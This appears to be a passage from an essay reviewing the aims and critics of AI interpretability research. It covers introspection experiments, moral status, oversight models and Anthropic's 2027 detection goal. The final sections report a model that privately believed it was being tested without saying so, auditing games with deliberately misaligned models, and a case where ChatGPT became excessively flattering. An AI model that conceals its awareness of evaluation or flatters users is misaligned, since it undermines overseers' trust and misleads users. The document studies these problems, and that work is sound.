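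Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, thinks AI gives people, for the first time, a second example of something like rational thought, and one they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no use.

A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had been thinking about the Earth's place in the universe for years. Bau agreed and revised the post. The correction supports a compromise more than Bau's original case. Under that compromise, researchers would follow their curiosity, but about questions that evidence could settle. The Galileo story also leaves out everyone who pointed a new instrument at something and learned nothing. This aim would succeed if it produced a theory of, say, how models represent beliefs that correctly predicted something rival theories got wrong.

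Bau ranks "empowerment" as the highest aim, above knowledge for its own sake. He means helping people to keep learning and understanding in a world full of capable AI. His example is the study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. This suggests measuring success by testing the people instead of the model.

### Whether a model has states that matter morally

If a model could suffer, people might owe it something. Amodei mentions, as one of the more exotic consequences of opacity, that it is hard to judge whether AI systems are sentient and might deserve rights. Asking a model about its feelings doesn't help much, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them and could do so without having any itself. Similarly, Claude learned to describe addition as carrying the 1, although it doesn't add that way.

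Some interpretability findings bear on whether models have feelings. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts and that these influence what it writes. But a model needs some representation of grief to write a convincing funeral scene, and a novelist can write one without grieving. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also lists evidence that models can introspect. In that research, the team planted a concept in a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is better evidence than an unchecked self-report, because the researchers knew the right answer. Still, a system can report its internal state accurately without having feelings, as a car's fuel gauge does.

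To settle whether an AI system deserves moral concern, people would need to know which internal states matter morally and how to find them. Interpretability can help only with finding them. According to global workspace theory, for example, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Researchers can look for a similar arrangement in a model. Finding one would give people who accept the theory a reason for concern, but not people who think consciousness requires a living body.

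Auditors can practise on models with planted faults, but researchers can't check a test for suffering this way, because nobody can prepare a model that everyone agrees is suffering. For now, they can at most conclude that if a particular theory is right, a model has the relevant states. That could still matter to a company deciding whether to take a cheap precaution.

### What people are owed

Amodei ends his essay by saying that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform the economy and our lives. He doesn't spell out an argument, but it might go like this:

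1. People are owed an understanding of anything that will greatly affect their lives.
2. Powerful AI will greatly affect everyone's life.
3. Therefore, people are owed an understanding of powerful AI.

Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. Few people can explain how a vaccine works or how a central bank sets interest rates, and it would be odd to say that someone has wronged them all. They seem to be owed competent people who understand these things, answer questions honestly and face consequences if they don't. It also matters who those people are. If only forty Anthropic employees understood Claude, humanity would understand it in a sense, but the public would have to take the company's word for everything. On regulation, Orgad and colleagues similarly don't want to measure success by the insight of "a handful of researchers staring at neuron visualizations".

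One goal for interpretability research is an AI system that can answer questions about another AI system, such as whether that system treats users differently once it has guessed something about their identity. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), from the AI oversight laboratory Transluce, proposes training a model to do this. It would turn a question into something testable, produce the data, and give people good reason to trust the result. Transluce plans to train it on a large collection of experiments. Someone without technical training could then ask a question, and an independent expert could check the answer.

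This would give people assurance, but perhaps not understanding, since the system answering their questions would be another large network. Whether assurance is enough depends on why understanding matters. If it matters because it keeps people safe and lets them object, reliable answers may be all they need. If people are owed understanding out of respect, as a patient is owed the truth about an untreatable illness, then the answers also have to make sense to them, even if the knowledge changes no decision.

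### The sceptics

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the original programme rests on a mistake. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Mechanistic interpretability assumes that people can start from a model's small parts and work up to an explanation simple enough to grasp.
2. Very complex systems seldom allow this. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by following molecules.
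3. Large language models are very complex systems.
4. Therefore, researchers should start from large-scale patterns in a model instead.

Potts replies to such arguments that biologists face a harder task and aren't discouraged. Premise 2 also hides a lot of variety. Some diseases come from hundreds of genes acting together, but sickle-cell disease comes from a change in one, and biologists had to study the small parts to find that out. Some of a model's behaviours probably have short explanations, while others don't. Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in saying that the field has provided no insight into how AI behaves, since circuit studies have helped explain why Claude invents facts about familiar names. Cammarata has also become more hopeful since they wrote.

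But later results support their practical advice. With steering vectors and probes, researchers start from a concept and look for a pattern across a whole layer, without explaining individual neurons. These methods beat sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's tests.

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it there. That may well be true of its exact actions. But developers can't safely run a model in the situations that worry people most, and they usually need a rougher prediction, such as whether the model would lie. The essay accepts that rough models of an agent might make such predictions.

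Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's objection to interpretability research began when someone asked, after a talk on the subject, what the point of it was, and he had no good answer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) writes that he has never seen anyone in industry use a particular tool for highlighting images, and that researchers studying induction heads may be on their way to rediscovering simple text matching. He admits that these are feelings, not arguments, and then examines the proposed benefits of interpretability one at a time.

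Induction heads are an awkward example for him, because they had already helped engineers design H3. His argument was stronger on safety. Two years later, Potts, who defends the field, conceded that he still had no safety success to point to. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, studying activations played no part. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability in case those tests stop working, as he expects they will. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, published the next month, suggests that this would happen sooner than it had seemed.

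### The opposite complaint

Other critics think the field is becoming too practical. A researcher who studies activations has to do more work than one who writes better prompts, and pragmatists judge both by the same score. Research that teaches people something about models but scores lower than a better prompt may disappear. Some critics add that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

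Someone could get better and better results with natural language autoencoders and never learn how the model being studied works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

Nanda's team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to keep doing it. It argues only that most researchers already prefer such work, so the next person choosing a research direction should probably choose something practical. The team's own experience supports the case for practical work. In early 2024 it sought understanding without a practical test, and by its own account it learned very little about whether sparse autoencoders could provide that understanding.

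The team's claim about the next researcher is less convincing now than when it was made. Anthropic's team also works to a horizon of 6 to 18 months, so two of the best-resourced groups have moved in the same direction, and a newcomer who wants to pursue full understanding has less competition. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a middle course. It agrees with the pragmatists that research must be tested against real behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something.

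### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming something like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035).

By December 2026, developers were using evidence from inside models in real audits, which was barely happening when he wrote. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to diagnose worrying behaviour, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.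 Agents with the tool could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which all the successful teams in the earlier auditing game had.

None of these methods comes close to reliably detecting most problems. Anthropic did not learn from its audits how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Tools that examine a model's internals added little in AuditBench and in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on faults that nobody had planted.

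The word "most" makes the goal hard to score, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Anthropic could set a fairer test by having one team plant a wide range of faults and recording how many another team finds with and without internal tools. It could then check the same tools against every real fault that comes to light after release. The goal for 2027 looks out of reach on the evidence so far. The forecast for the 2030s could still come true, but the team most likely to achieve it has just shifted much of its effort to problems it hopes to solve within 18 months.
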